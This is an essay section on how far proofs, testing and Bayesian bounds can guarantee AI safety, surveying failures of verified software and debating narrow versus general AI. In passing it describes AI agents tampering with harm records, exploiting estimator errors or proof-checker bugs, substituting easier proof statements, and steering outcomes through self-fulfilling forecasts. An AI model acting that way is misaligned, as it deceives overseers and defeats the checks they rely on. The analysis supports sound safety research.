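An alternative to a proof that depends on a model is to run the system and count its failures. Suppose each trial fails independently with the same probability p. The chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent when p is 3/n. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that p is at most about 3/n. For example, 300 trials without a failure support a claim of at most about one failure in 100.

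Testing works well for moderate reliability claims, but aviation needs extreme ones. To show that a system fails at most once in a billion hours, testers need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the test would still take 34 years, during which nobody could change the design.

Butler and Finelli of NASA looked for ways round this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. One idea was to extrapolate from how the failure probability falls as bugs are repaired. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input had fallen from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding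 the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. As with the car's camera and radar, this helps much less if the failures aren't independent, and programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. For very reliable programs, testing can't settle whether failures are independent. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run them for a century and probably never see it happen. Shared failures may also limit how much AI models can catch by checking one another, especially if they were trained on much the same data.

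Systems that act rarely are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. They set such cases aside because aircraft controllers handle about ten inputs a second or more. But for an AI system that makes slow decisions, testing a month's decision in a tenth of a second requires a simulation of that month, which is itself a world model.

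Littlewood likewise concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability that way is difficult.

These limits strengthen the case for proofs, but they also apply to ε. Showing by observation alone that a world model is wrong at most once in a billion hours would again take three billion hours of observation. A proof therefore shifts the testing from the system to the assumptions, which helps a great deal when many systems share the same assumptions. People have tested the law of gravity in every bridge and aircraft, so a proof that relies on it needs little new evidence for it. But an assumption about how one new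 drug affects blood sugar may rest on data from a few hundred patients.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the past errors of any predictor, including a neural network that nobody understands, into a guarantee about its next prediction. Suppose a network predicts the patient's blood sugar an hour ahead. An engineer collects 99 predictions that played no part in training, notes how far off each one was, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th error is 1.8, the pump adds a margin of 1.8 on each side of the network's next prediction. The true value then has at least a 95 percent chance of falling within this range.

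This holds because, if the next case is like the 99 earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the enlarged ranking. In 95 of those places, the error is no larger than 1.8. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the network doesn't have to be good, since a bad network gets wider margins.

The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. An illness or a new diet can break this condition. A new version of the pump can also break it by giving different doses, which change the blood sugar the pump is meant to predict. An adversary can break it deliberately by choosing the next case. Some variants of the method widen the margin after each miss, which keeps the long-run share of misses near the target even when conditions change, but even the first miss could kill the patient.

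The 95 percent is also an average over all cases. If the patient exercises a tenth of the time, the range could always be right at rest and only half the time after exercise, and the average would still be 95 percent. The method also needs more past cases to guarantee a lower error rate. With 99 cases, the lowest rate it can guarantee with a finite margin is 1 percent, and a rate of one in a billion would take about a billion cases.

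### A Bayesian bound on harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, replace the single world model with many rival theories. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which rises or falls according to how well the theory predicts the data. Before the system acts, every theory gives its own estimate of the chance of harm. For a proposed dose of insulin, the result might look like this:

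| Theory about the patient | Probability after the data | Chance that the dose does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Raised sensitivity | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Very high sensitivity | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The probability-weighted average is about 1.2 percent. But if the patient is very highly sensitive, the true chance is 50 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore rely on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

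They rank the theories from most to least probable and call a theory "plausible" if it accounts for at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all theories above it. Raised sensitivity accounts for 0.08 out of 0.98, or about 8 percent, and very high sensitivity for 2 percent. With α at 0.05, only the top two theories are plausible, and the estimated risk is 1 percent. Lowering α to 0.01 adds the third theory and raises the estimate to 50 percent.

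The theorem guarantees that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the estimate, however long the system runs. If the three theories start out equally likely, 95 percent confidence requires α to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. Very high sensitivity then stays on the list, and a pump with a risk limit of 2 percent, for example, has to withhold the dose. For 80 percent confidence, α can be 0.06, and the pump gives the dose.

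The researchers also prove a simpler result for independent data from an unchanging source. In this case, the system picks the theory for which probability times harm is greatest. After enough data, its risk estimate is at least as high as the true risk, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

Both results assume that the true theory is among the candidates. This is easier to satisfy than requiring a single model to be correct, but the system has to be more cautious as the list grows. With a million equally likely theories and 95 percent confidence, α must be below one in 20 million, so a theory that the data have almost ruled out can still block an action.

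Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a small game. An agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 rounds, and a hidden rule, one of 1,024 possibilities, determines the average reward of each option. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game. With α near zero, the safeguard rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α near 1, the agent died often. At values in between, the safeguard did about as well as one that used the weighted average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. In this game, the theorem gives no assurance once α exceeds 1/1,024. The safeguard overestimated the risk more often than the theorem required, but with a large α this was mainly true of the less dangerous options. For options with a 50 percent chance of an explosion, it usually underestimated the risk.

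The method spares developers from having to write down what counts as harm, but they still need data about harm, and those data could mislead the system. As long as the records are accurate, no observation can distinguish a theory that predicts harm from one that predicts recorded harm. An agent that could tamper with the records could hurt people and still do well under the second theory. Bengio and colleagues point out that with a small enough α, the system keeps considering both theories. If the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the system can avoid the first attempt to tamper.

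The researchers list several unsolved problems, including excessive caution and the difficulty of computing the probabilities, which they expect to estimate with a trained neural network. For the pump, doctors could write out the plausible theories by hand and compute everything exactly, but a general-purpose agent would need the network's estimates. The researchers ask how anyone could be sure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit the network's mistakes. The bound covers the true theory's risk only if the estimates are right, and nobody can yet prove that for a network of the size required.

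## How have systems that were proved correct failed anyway?

Software has crashed, leaked messages and lost data despite valid proofs, even though a proof about software needs no model of a patient's body. If the proof is valid, the fault must lie in the trusted base: the specification, the assumptions, the unverified code around the verified part, the proof checker or the hardware. Past failures show which of these go wrong in practice.

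### Three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, so that the service continues if one of them fails. Such systems are hard to program because messages may arrive late, twice or not at all. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs.

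Eleven of the bugs were in or around the shim layer, the mostly unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim relied on each client request arriving in one piece, so a request that came in two crashed the server. Chapar's shim accepted the same update twice, which let an old value overwrite a newer one. One crash happened in code generated from a verified function. The function was correct, but the proof didn't cover how much memory it used, and the program ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind another.

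Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's program carried out each request only once, even if the network delivered it twice, but its specification didn't require this. The researchers switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. A bank using the changed program could process the same payment twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this property.

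The other three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output after the line with the error count, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. When the prover crashed, the build tool reported that any program had passed, even one that asserted something plainly false.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the implementation of the protocols themselves, though mature unverified systems have many such bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs. The faulty interface components typically had only a few hundred lines of code, so the researchers built a testing toolkit for them that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

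Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that the fair comparison is with systems developed with the same resources using other techniques. The study doesn't make that comparison, and it covers only three research prototypes. It shows where to look for bugs once a proof exists, but not whether the proof was the best use of resources.

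### A verified compiler and its rivals

Compilers allow a more direct comparison, because many of them do the same job. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each one with several compilers and ran the results. If the compiled versions gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years, they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers.

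The testing tool Csmith found bugs in CompCert, a compiler that comes with a proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Six were in the unverified front end, the part that first reads the program. Two more arose because the proof's description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The assembler, a separate tool, rejected the faulty code in those two cases.

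The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, which rearranges code to make it faster, but they found 49 in GCC's and 75 in LLVM's. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. The researchers tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and by early 2011 its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith, their testing tool, couldn't find an error that produced wrong code.

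Random testing can miss bugs. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that other methods found many more bugs in GCC and LLVM after Csmith had apparently stopped finding any. Csmith's test programs contained no strings or floating-point numbers, for example. But this limitation applied to every compiler, so it doesn't explain why CompCert did so much better than the others.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

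When a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 protocol, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on an encryption key. In 2005, researchers published a proof that outsiders can't learn this key. Others proved that the encryption itself is secure if the sender never uses the same message number twice with one key. As Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) explains, both results seem to be correct. Together they say:

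- handshake completed → key secret
- (key secret) and (no message number repeats) → messages secret

Researchers had proved that the Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2 keeps its encryption key secret, but nobody had proved that it never repeats message numbers under the same key. In 2017, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, by Vanhoef and Piessens, showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which reset its message numbers to zero. The attacker could then read some of the messages without learning the key.

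The standard runs to more than 3,000 pages, and the fault arose from how the handshake interacts with a feature for resending lost messages. The first repairs rested on informal arguments, and in 2018 the same two researchers found ways to bypass them. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger then built the first model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks, in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020). The model includes features that seem irrelevant to security, such as a power-saving sleep mode. It also drops the usual assumption of perfect encryption, so an attacker in the model can exploit repeated numbers. They used it to prove that certain later repairs are sufficient. The proof covers only the protocol's design, so a router's software could still implement the protocol wrongly.

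### Processor and memory faults

Most software proofs assume that memory holds whatever the program last wrote there. In 2014, researchers reported that on ordinary memory chips, reading one row of cells often enough can flip bits in neighbouring rows, a fault known as Rowhammer. They produced these flips in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A program proved never to write outside its own memory may therefore still change another program's data.

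Spectre, a family of processor flaws disclosed in January 2018, breaks a different assumption, about how the processor behaves. To save time, processors carry out some instructions before it is clear whether the program needs them, and discard the results if it doesn't. The discarded work still affects how long later memory accesses take, and another program can sometimes infer secrets from these delays. A proof that one program can't read another's memory doesn't rule out this leak if its model of the processor omits timing. The original seL4 proof, for instance, assumed that the hardware was correct.

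### Rounding errors in neural network verifiers

Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network with about seven significant digits and round after each step, so 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes out as 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 when the subtraction is done first. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, and they also round their own calculations.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) explain why rounding error can always cause trouble. A picture's margin is the smallest lead that the correct label keeps over all other labels when the picture changes within the permitted range. This margin is positive for some pictures and negative for others, and it changes continuously from one picture to the next. However small the rounding error is, some pictures in between must therefore have a positive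 margin that is even smaller. In exact arithmetic the label is stable for these pictures, but rounding on a real computer may change it.

They adjusted the brightness of test pictures and, for each of five ways of computing the same network, found pictures that the network mislabelled although the verifier had declared this impossible. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) independently found failures on unaltered test pictures too.

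Such pictures are unlikely to turn up by accident, but an attacker can search for them. Jia and Rinard also designed networks for which a verifier gives wrong results, which matters to anyone who uses verification to decide whether to accept a stranger's network. A sound verifier has to allow for rounding. If rounding changes each label's score by at most e, a lead of more than 2e is enough to keep the top label first, but somebody has to prove that bound for the particular software and processor that will run the network.

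### What AI tools found in 2026

AI systems have made it much easier to search for the remaining bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes an experiment with lean-zip, a file compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original.

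The writer had a Claude agent search the code for bugs, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the proofs wouldn't discourage it from looking. After 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the program's own Lean code, but it had found a crash in the unproved code that reads the headers of archive files. The header of a tiny file could list an enormous size for its contents, and the program would try to reserve that much memory. The theorem about compression doesn't rule this out, because it covers only data that the program has compressed itself.

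The agent also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use. This error was more serious because it was in every version of Lean until then and could affect any program that used the faulty function.

A dispute over cryptographic software shows how hard it can be to agree on what a proof covered. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reported 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from the company Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order mistake that made some decryption fail in Signal. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, later raised the total to 16 across six projects. *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, 2026) attributes them to unverified wrappers, wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms (assumptions that lead to a contradiction).

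Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* replied that not all of libcrux is verified and that the documentation lists which parts are. It also said that "no bugs have been found in the verified code", which Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) disputes. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a bug in verified code, for example when code exactly matches a wrong specification. Kobeissi's *Verification Facade* (2026) also argues that Cryspen's tools don't always translate the programmer's code faithfully into the version they verify. If so, the translator is another part of the trusted base that can fail.

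### False proofs that passed the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians have failed to settle it for nearly a century.

Kumar's proof was wrong, but Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug in the kernel, the small core program that decides whether a proof is valid. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that the proof also passed Nanoda, an independently written checker. According to Lean's release note (2026), Nanoda had an unrelated bug, and a single proof could exploit both. Two independent checkers therefore protect well against accidental errors, but much less well against someone who searches for a proof that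 gets past both.

Lean's developers submitted a fix within an hour of the report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (relayed by skybrian). A security advisory on Openwall (2026) told organisations that rely on Lean for security to recheck their existing proofs with the corrected kernel. Less than a week earlier, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug was less serious because, according to Lean's developers, it did not affect the recommended way of checking untrusted proofs.

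A proof can also bypass the kernel. Lean has a shortcut that accepts the result of running compiled code as a step in a proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its definition in Lean's logic. The company's researchers combined the two answers to derive a contradiction, and from that a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and the list showed that this one depended on the compiler.

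Engineers can choose which tools to trust, but they always have to trust something. SampCert, which Amazon uses to add random noise to data for privacy, avoids Lean's compiler by using a tool its developers wrote to turn verified code into a working program. As Lean FRO notes, they then have to trust that tool instead of the compiler.

The simplest way to get a misleading proof past Lean doesn't require a bug in Lean. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes replace a statement with one that is easier to prove and don't show that the two are equivalent. Rute (2025) wrote in December that AI systems rarely exploited Lean's quirks to make a bad proof look valid. That may change as developers train models to get proofs accepted. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post from September 2026, argues that such training will teach models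 to exploit flaws in the checker, and that a model skilled at this could probably deceive people too. The argument is plausible, because training rewards whatever the checker accepts, and the July bugs show that AI can help find proofs the checker should have rejected.

### Where the faults lay

| Type of fault | System | What the proof covered | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | IronFleet | Several servers behave like one | The proof allowed a server to carry out a request twice |
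| Assumptions | WPA2 | The key stays secret | Message numbers repeated, so messages leaked |
| Assumptions | CompCert for PowerPC | Compiled code keeps the program's meaning | The processor model left out a size limit |
| Assumptions | Neural network verifiers | The label is stable in exact arithmetic | Rounding changed the label |
| Unverified code | Verdi and Chapar | The protocol keeps data consistent | Network and disk code crashed or corrupted data |
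| Unverified code | CompCert's front end | Later stages keep the program's meaning | The front end had already changed it |
| Unverified code | lean-zip | Decompression restores the data | The header reader crashed, and Lean's runtime had a memory error |
| Checker | IronFleet's build tool | Nothing, because the prover had crashed | The tool reported success |
| Checker | Lean's kernel | Nothing, because the proof was invalid | The kernel accepted it |
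| Hardware | Memory chips with Rowhammer | A program writes only to its own memory | Neighbouring data changed |
| Hardware | Processors with Spectre | A program can't read another's memory | Secrets leaked through timing |

An optimistic reading is that verification removed most of the errors it was meant to remove. People searched hard for errors in the distributed systems' protocols, CompCert's middle end and lean-zip's memory safety and found none, which supports this reading. A more pessimistic one is that the remaining errors are concentrated in the trusted base, where the proof doesn't detect them.

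Both readings fit the evidence, but which matters more depends on whether failures are accidental or caused by an attacker. If they are accidental, removing nine bugs out of ten makes a system much safer. But an attacker needs only one bug and can look for it in the parts of the system the proof doesn't cover. A capable AI system trying to get its proof accepted is in the same position as an attacker, so the pessimistic reading deserves more weight for AI safety than for an ordinary compiler.

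### How chip designers combine proof and testing

Chip designers have long had to deal with proofs that cover only part of a product. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give slightly wrong answers to some divisions, and replacing the chips cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing every division of two 64-bit numbers would take far too long, but engineers can prove a division circuit correct by splitting the problem into smaller parts. One such proof for 64-bit numbers, published in 2023, took seven and a half hours of computing and needs repeating only if the design changes.

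The same methods don't work for a whole chip, because each additional bit of memory doubles the number of states the chip can be in. So engineers run random programs on a simulation of the complete design and compare the results with those of a simpler reference model, much as Csmith compares compilers. For the Pentium 4, which Intel released in 2000, all the simulation before the first chips came back from the factory covered only a few minutes of real operation. Proofs about parts of the same processor found more than 100 bugs, and Intel's engineers thought their other checks would have missed about 20 of them.

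The two methods also support each other. The proof for a division circuit may assume that the rest of the chip never sends it a new task while it is busy. Engineers can turn this assumption into a monitor that raises an alarm if such a task arrives during a simulation of the whole chip. A similar monitor on Verdi's shim could have caught requests that arrived in pieces.

Even a perfect design can produce a faulty chip, since dust or a flaw in the silicon may ruin a circuit. Manufacturers therefore test every chip they make, including circuits whose designs they have proved correct.

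## Would systems limited enough to be proved safe be useful enough?

Engineers can prove a division circuit correct because it does one bounded job. Most successful proofs about AI systems also concern small or tightly limited ones. People who want society to rely on such systems usually argue roughly as follows:

1. Most of the benefits people want from AI, such as better medicine, scientific discoveries, cleaner energy, safer transport and secure software, don't require superintelligence.
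2. Narrower systems are easier to specify and verify.
3. Society can therefore have most of the benefits with much stronger guarantees.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a system can fall far short of superintelligence and still be too general to verify. Suppose 90 percent of the benefits don't need superintelligence, but only 30 percent can come from systems engineers can prove safe. Both premises would be true, yet society would have to give up most of the benefits or accept weaker guarantees.

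### Who makes the argument

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that people value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft. No single service needs every ability, so developers can build a specialised system for each one and automate building new systems as demand grows. Drexler sees no compelling practical reason to build a general agent that rewrites itself. Developers also have more control over specialised systems, because they can limit the information a component receives, test it separately, and have independently built systems check one another's work.

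Drexler expects these services to reach a superintelligent level, so he isn't arguing against superintelligence. He doesn't rely on proof either, and thinks developers can keep a system focused on a task without specifying the task formally.

In *Keep the Future Human*, last revised in March 2025, Aguirre (2023) would rule out systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. He would allow AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because it was very capable but narrow. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he claims that such tools can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". He defines a guarantee as a probability and a reason to believe it, and hopes that formal proof will supply many of these reasons. He says formal proof currently works for quite short programs and simple properties. He doesn't claim that every tool is safe, and compares tools to a chainsaw and uncontrollable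 AI to a pet tiger.

Tegmark makes the strongest claims for proof, because he wants AI systems to supply proofs with the tools they build. He would ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bars companies from selling drugs without figures for side effects.

The best-known version of the argument is the Statement on Superintelligence, launched in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The statement doesn't mention proof, and scientists could reach such a consensus through tests and experience alone. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*,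 adds that leading figures want controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education instead. In a US poll released with the statement, 64 percent said nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll doesn't show how many benefits people would give up for that.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting an AI system's agency instead of its knowledge. One part of its proposed "Scientist AI" would generate theories that explain the data, and the other would use these theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system could help scientists, estimate the risk of another AI system's actions so that software can block dangerous ones, and support research on building more capable AI safely.

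Such a system could even help choose experiments. Suppose two theories about a disease are equally probable. Test A would be positive under both, so it can't distinguish them, but test B would be positive under only one. A predictor can calculate that test B is more informative without wanting either result.

However, predictions can influence events. Suppose savers trust the system's forecasts about a bank. If it predicts failure, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, but if it predicts survival, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so a system that preferred one outcome could bring it about without being wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the system didn't exist or its forecasts had no effect.

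They also propose a training objective with a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data and the system's starting assumptions. More computing power should bring the system closer to this solution, and they say this gives hard safety guarantees in the limit. As with verifiers that are correct only in the limit, these guarantees don't establish how safe the system is after a finite amount of training.

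Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to bound that risk. In their design, software first separates "somebody claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. The predictor itself estimates that risk, so a dangerous predictor would have to give harmful answers and also underestimate their harm.

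The researchers group possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. Let R be the share of dangerous predictors in a group before training, and C the factor by which training can increase that share. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then roughly at most

C × R

R could be very small, because a dangerous predictor has to underestimate harm on many questions. Suppose it has to be wrong about 30 questions, and half of all predictors are wrong about each one. If the errors are independent, only about one predictor in a billion is wrong about all 30. Even if training makes such predictors 1,000 times more common, the risk is about one in a million. But if a single fault can lower all 30 estimates together, as snow can block a car's camera and radar at the same time, dangerous predictors may be far more common.

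The theorem also assumes that training doesn't favour dangerous predictors much. This is more plausible if training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its predictions, but the researchers concede that outsiders can't easily test whether a training process meets their formal condition. They also don't yet have a complete method for separating claims from facts. Their argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes, and developers still have to decide which event counts as harm.

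*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio co-leads, describes the result as a formal case based on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Researchers could test the assumptions by training many small predictors from different random starting points and counting how many underestimate harm across related questions. This could show that C × R is too large. But to confirm with 95 percent confidence that the risk is at most one in a million, they would have to train about three million predictors and find none dangerous.

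### What the applications show

The table compares some applications by how much they have achieved, how general the AI system has to be, and what kind of guarantee is available.

| Application | Benefit shown | Generality needed | Guarantee available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Predicted shapes for about 200 million proteins | One task | A confidence score for each prediction |
| Grid balancing | Large savings expected, but not yet shown with proved systems | One task, plus forecasts of demand | Proof that a schedule respects the limits in a model of the grid |
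| Driver assistance | About half as many rear-end crashes with automatic braking | One task, on open roads | Proof about the braking rule, measurements for recognition |
| Drug discovery | Promising results in early trials | Several kinds of scientific work | Statistics from clinical trials |
| Research mathematics | New theorems | A general model | Proof of each formalised theorem |
| Large software projects | Working programs, some of them verified | A general model | Proof that the finished program meets its specification |

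The strongest evidence that narrow AI can be very useful is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. In a 2020 contest, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But nobody proved AlphaFold safe or correct, so it does not show that useful systems can be proved safe. Using it carries little risk because it outputs only a shape, which scientists can check in a laboratory before relying on it.

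Grid balancing is better suited to proof. Suppose two identical power lines supply a town, and each can carry 100 megawatts. Together they could carry 200, but if one fails, the other has to carry everything. A schedule that survives the loss of either line can therefore send the town at most 100 megawatts. An untrusted AI system can search for the cheapest schedule, and a small verified program can reject any that exceeds this limit.

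A proof still guarantees only what its rule covers. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power after voltages rose too high, which a check on line capacity alone wouldn't prevent. Ammann estimates that applications in grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design could each bring benefits worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. These figures are targets for a research programme, not results. The evidence would be much stronger if a grid operator ran a verified system for several years and published the savings and failures.

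Drug discovery depends less on formal proof, because nobody has a complete model of the body. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for a lung disease and to design a molecule that acts on it. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 in the placebo group. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. Although AI can speed up the search for a drug, the evidence that the drug is safe still comes from testing it in patients.

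### When general models do the specialised work

In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, general language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five. By late 2026, general models were producing hundreds of manuscripts of research mathematics, and general coding agents had overtaken specialised systems at writing proofs about software.

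The same has happened with ordinary programming. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, without human help, rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for analysing biological data. The work would have taken people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. A few years earlier, one might have expected it to require separate tools for design, coding and debugging.

These results weaken the claim that narrow systems are enough, though they don't show that anyone needs superintelligence. They also complicate the claim that narrowness makes proof easier. Very general models do much of the work in mathematics, yet it has the strongest guarantees in the table because a small program can check a finished proof. Protein prediction is much narrower, but no program can certify a predicted shape. For guarantees about an AI system's output, ease of checking therefore matters more than how narrow the system is.

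Drexler partly answers this by pointing out that a system with a narrow task may have broad knowledge. A translator, for example, does better if it understands the world the text describes. A general model that only translates would still provide a bounded service. But limiting the task does little to help an engineer verify the model itself, because the model's internal calculations remain just as complicated.

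A fair test would compare the best narrow and general systems on the same jobs, with the same budget and the same checks on the results. If narrow systems regularly come close, society can have most of the benefits without general ones. If the gap keeps growing, the case for provably safe systems will have to rely on general models whose outputs must pass a checker.

### The cost of waiting

Aguirre admits that his approach would delay some cures, and calls this "a real cost". He replies that humanity can always build more powerful systems later, once it knows how to make them safe, and almost everyone would still benefit. This is true of future generations, but about 60 million people die every year, and a later cure won't help them.

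Suppose superintelligence would prevent 30 million deaths a year. A ten-year delay would then allow 300 million deaths that it could have prevented, equal to about 3.7 percent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than roughly 3.7 percentage points.

If narrower tools could prevent two thirds of those deaths anyway, the threshold falls to about 1.2 points. The case for waiting gets stronger as safe tools become more useful, even if they never match superintelligence. But nobody has good estimates of the lives saved or the reduction in risk. Experience with tools in medicine can improve the estimate of lives saved, but the estimate of risk reduction depends on disputed arguments about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

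### Narrow systems without a specification

Breast cancer screening is a narrow task, and AI already does it well. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI-supported screening found 29 percent more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists and reduced the reading work by 44 percent.

Nobody can write a formula for which patterns in an X-ray image show cancer. Doctors confirm a diagnosis by examining tissue, and they may not discover a missed cancer until years later. Finding more cancers isn't always better, since some would never have harmed the patient. Engineers could prove that every image with a high risk score goes to two radiologists, but this wouldn't help a patient whose cancer gets a low score.

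Scientific models have a similar problem. Ammann wants to make models of climate, epidemics and ecosystems easier to audit, but says verification in these areas may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent epidemic model can still predict far too few cases.

Ammann's programme lists about 40 possible applications, from cryptographic libraries to vaccine supply chains. Researchers could ask specialists in each field to write a specification they would accept as sufficient, then ask other specialists to look for a harmful system that meets it. If most specifications pass this test, narrowness makes verification practical. If only those for software and machines pass, the argument applies to much less of medicine and science than its supporters suggest.

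### Narrow systems that are dangerous

A narrow system can also be dangerous because it does its one task well. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used an AI model trained on genetic sequences to design viruses that infect bacteria. They tried about 300 designs, and 16 worked. Such viruses could treat infections that resist antibiotics. The model's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data, but someone with a copy of the model could train it further on those viruses' genetic sequences.

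The same year, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that protein design tools could rewrite known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. After an update, the software still missed about 3 percent of the versions that seemed most likely to work. A proof that a machine never makes a sequence on a list wouldn't cover these new versions, because they aren't on the list.

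Neither tool needs goals or general intelligence to be dangerous. Scientist AI has the same weakness, since an accurate answer about how to build a weapon could help somebody build one. Narrowness mainly reduces the risk that a system pursues its own aims. It reduces misuse only if the task is harmless or someone controls who can use the system.

### Can limited tools compete?

Even if limited tools are useful, people may prefer something more powerful. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds calls AI-written verified software "uncompetitive" as a substitute for general AI. Explicit programs won't beat machine learning at the tasks where it is strongest, so people will still want trained models for some tasks, and the risks of those models will remain.

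A company's choice also depends on who pays for accidents. Suppose a general agent earns a company £1 million a year more than a verified tool, but has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that costs the company £500 million and everybody else £2 billion. The company's expected loss is £500,000 a year, so it chooses the agent. The expected loss to everyone together is £2.5 million a year, so society would be better off with the tool, and the company would choose it if it had to pay for all the damage.

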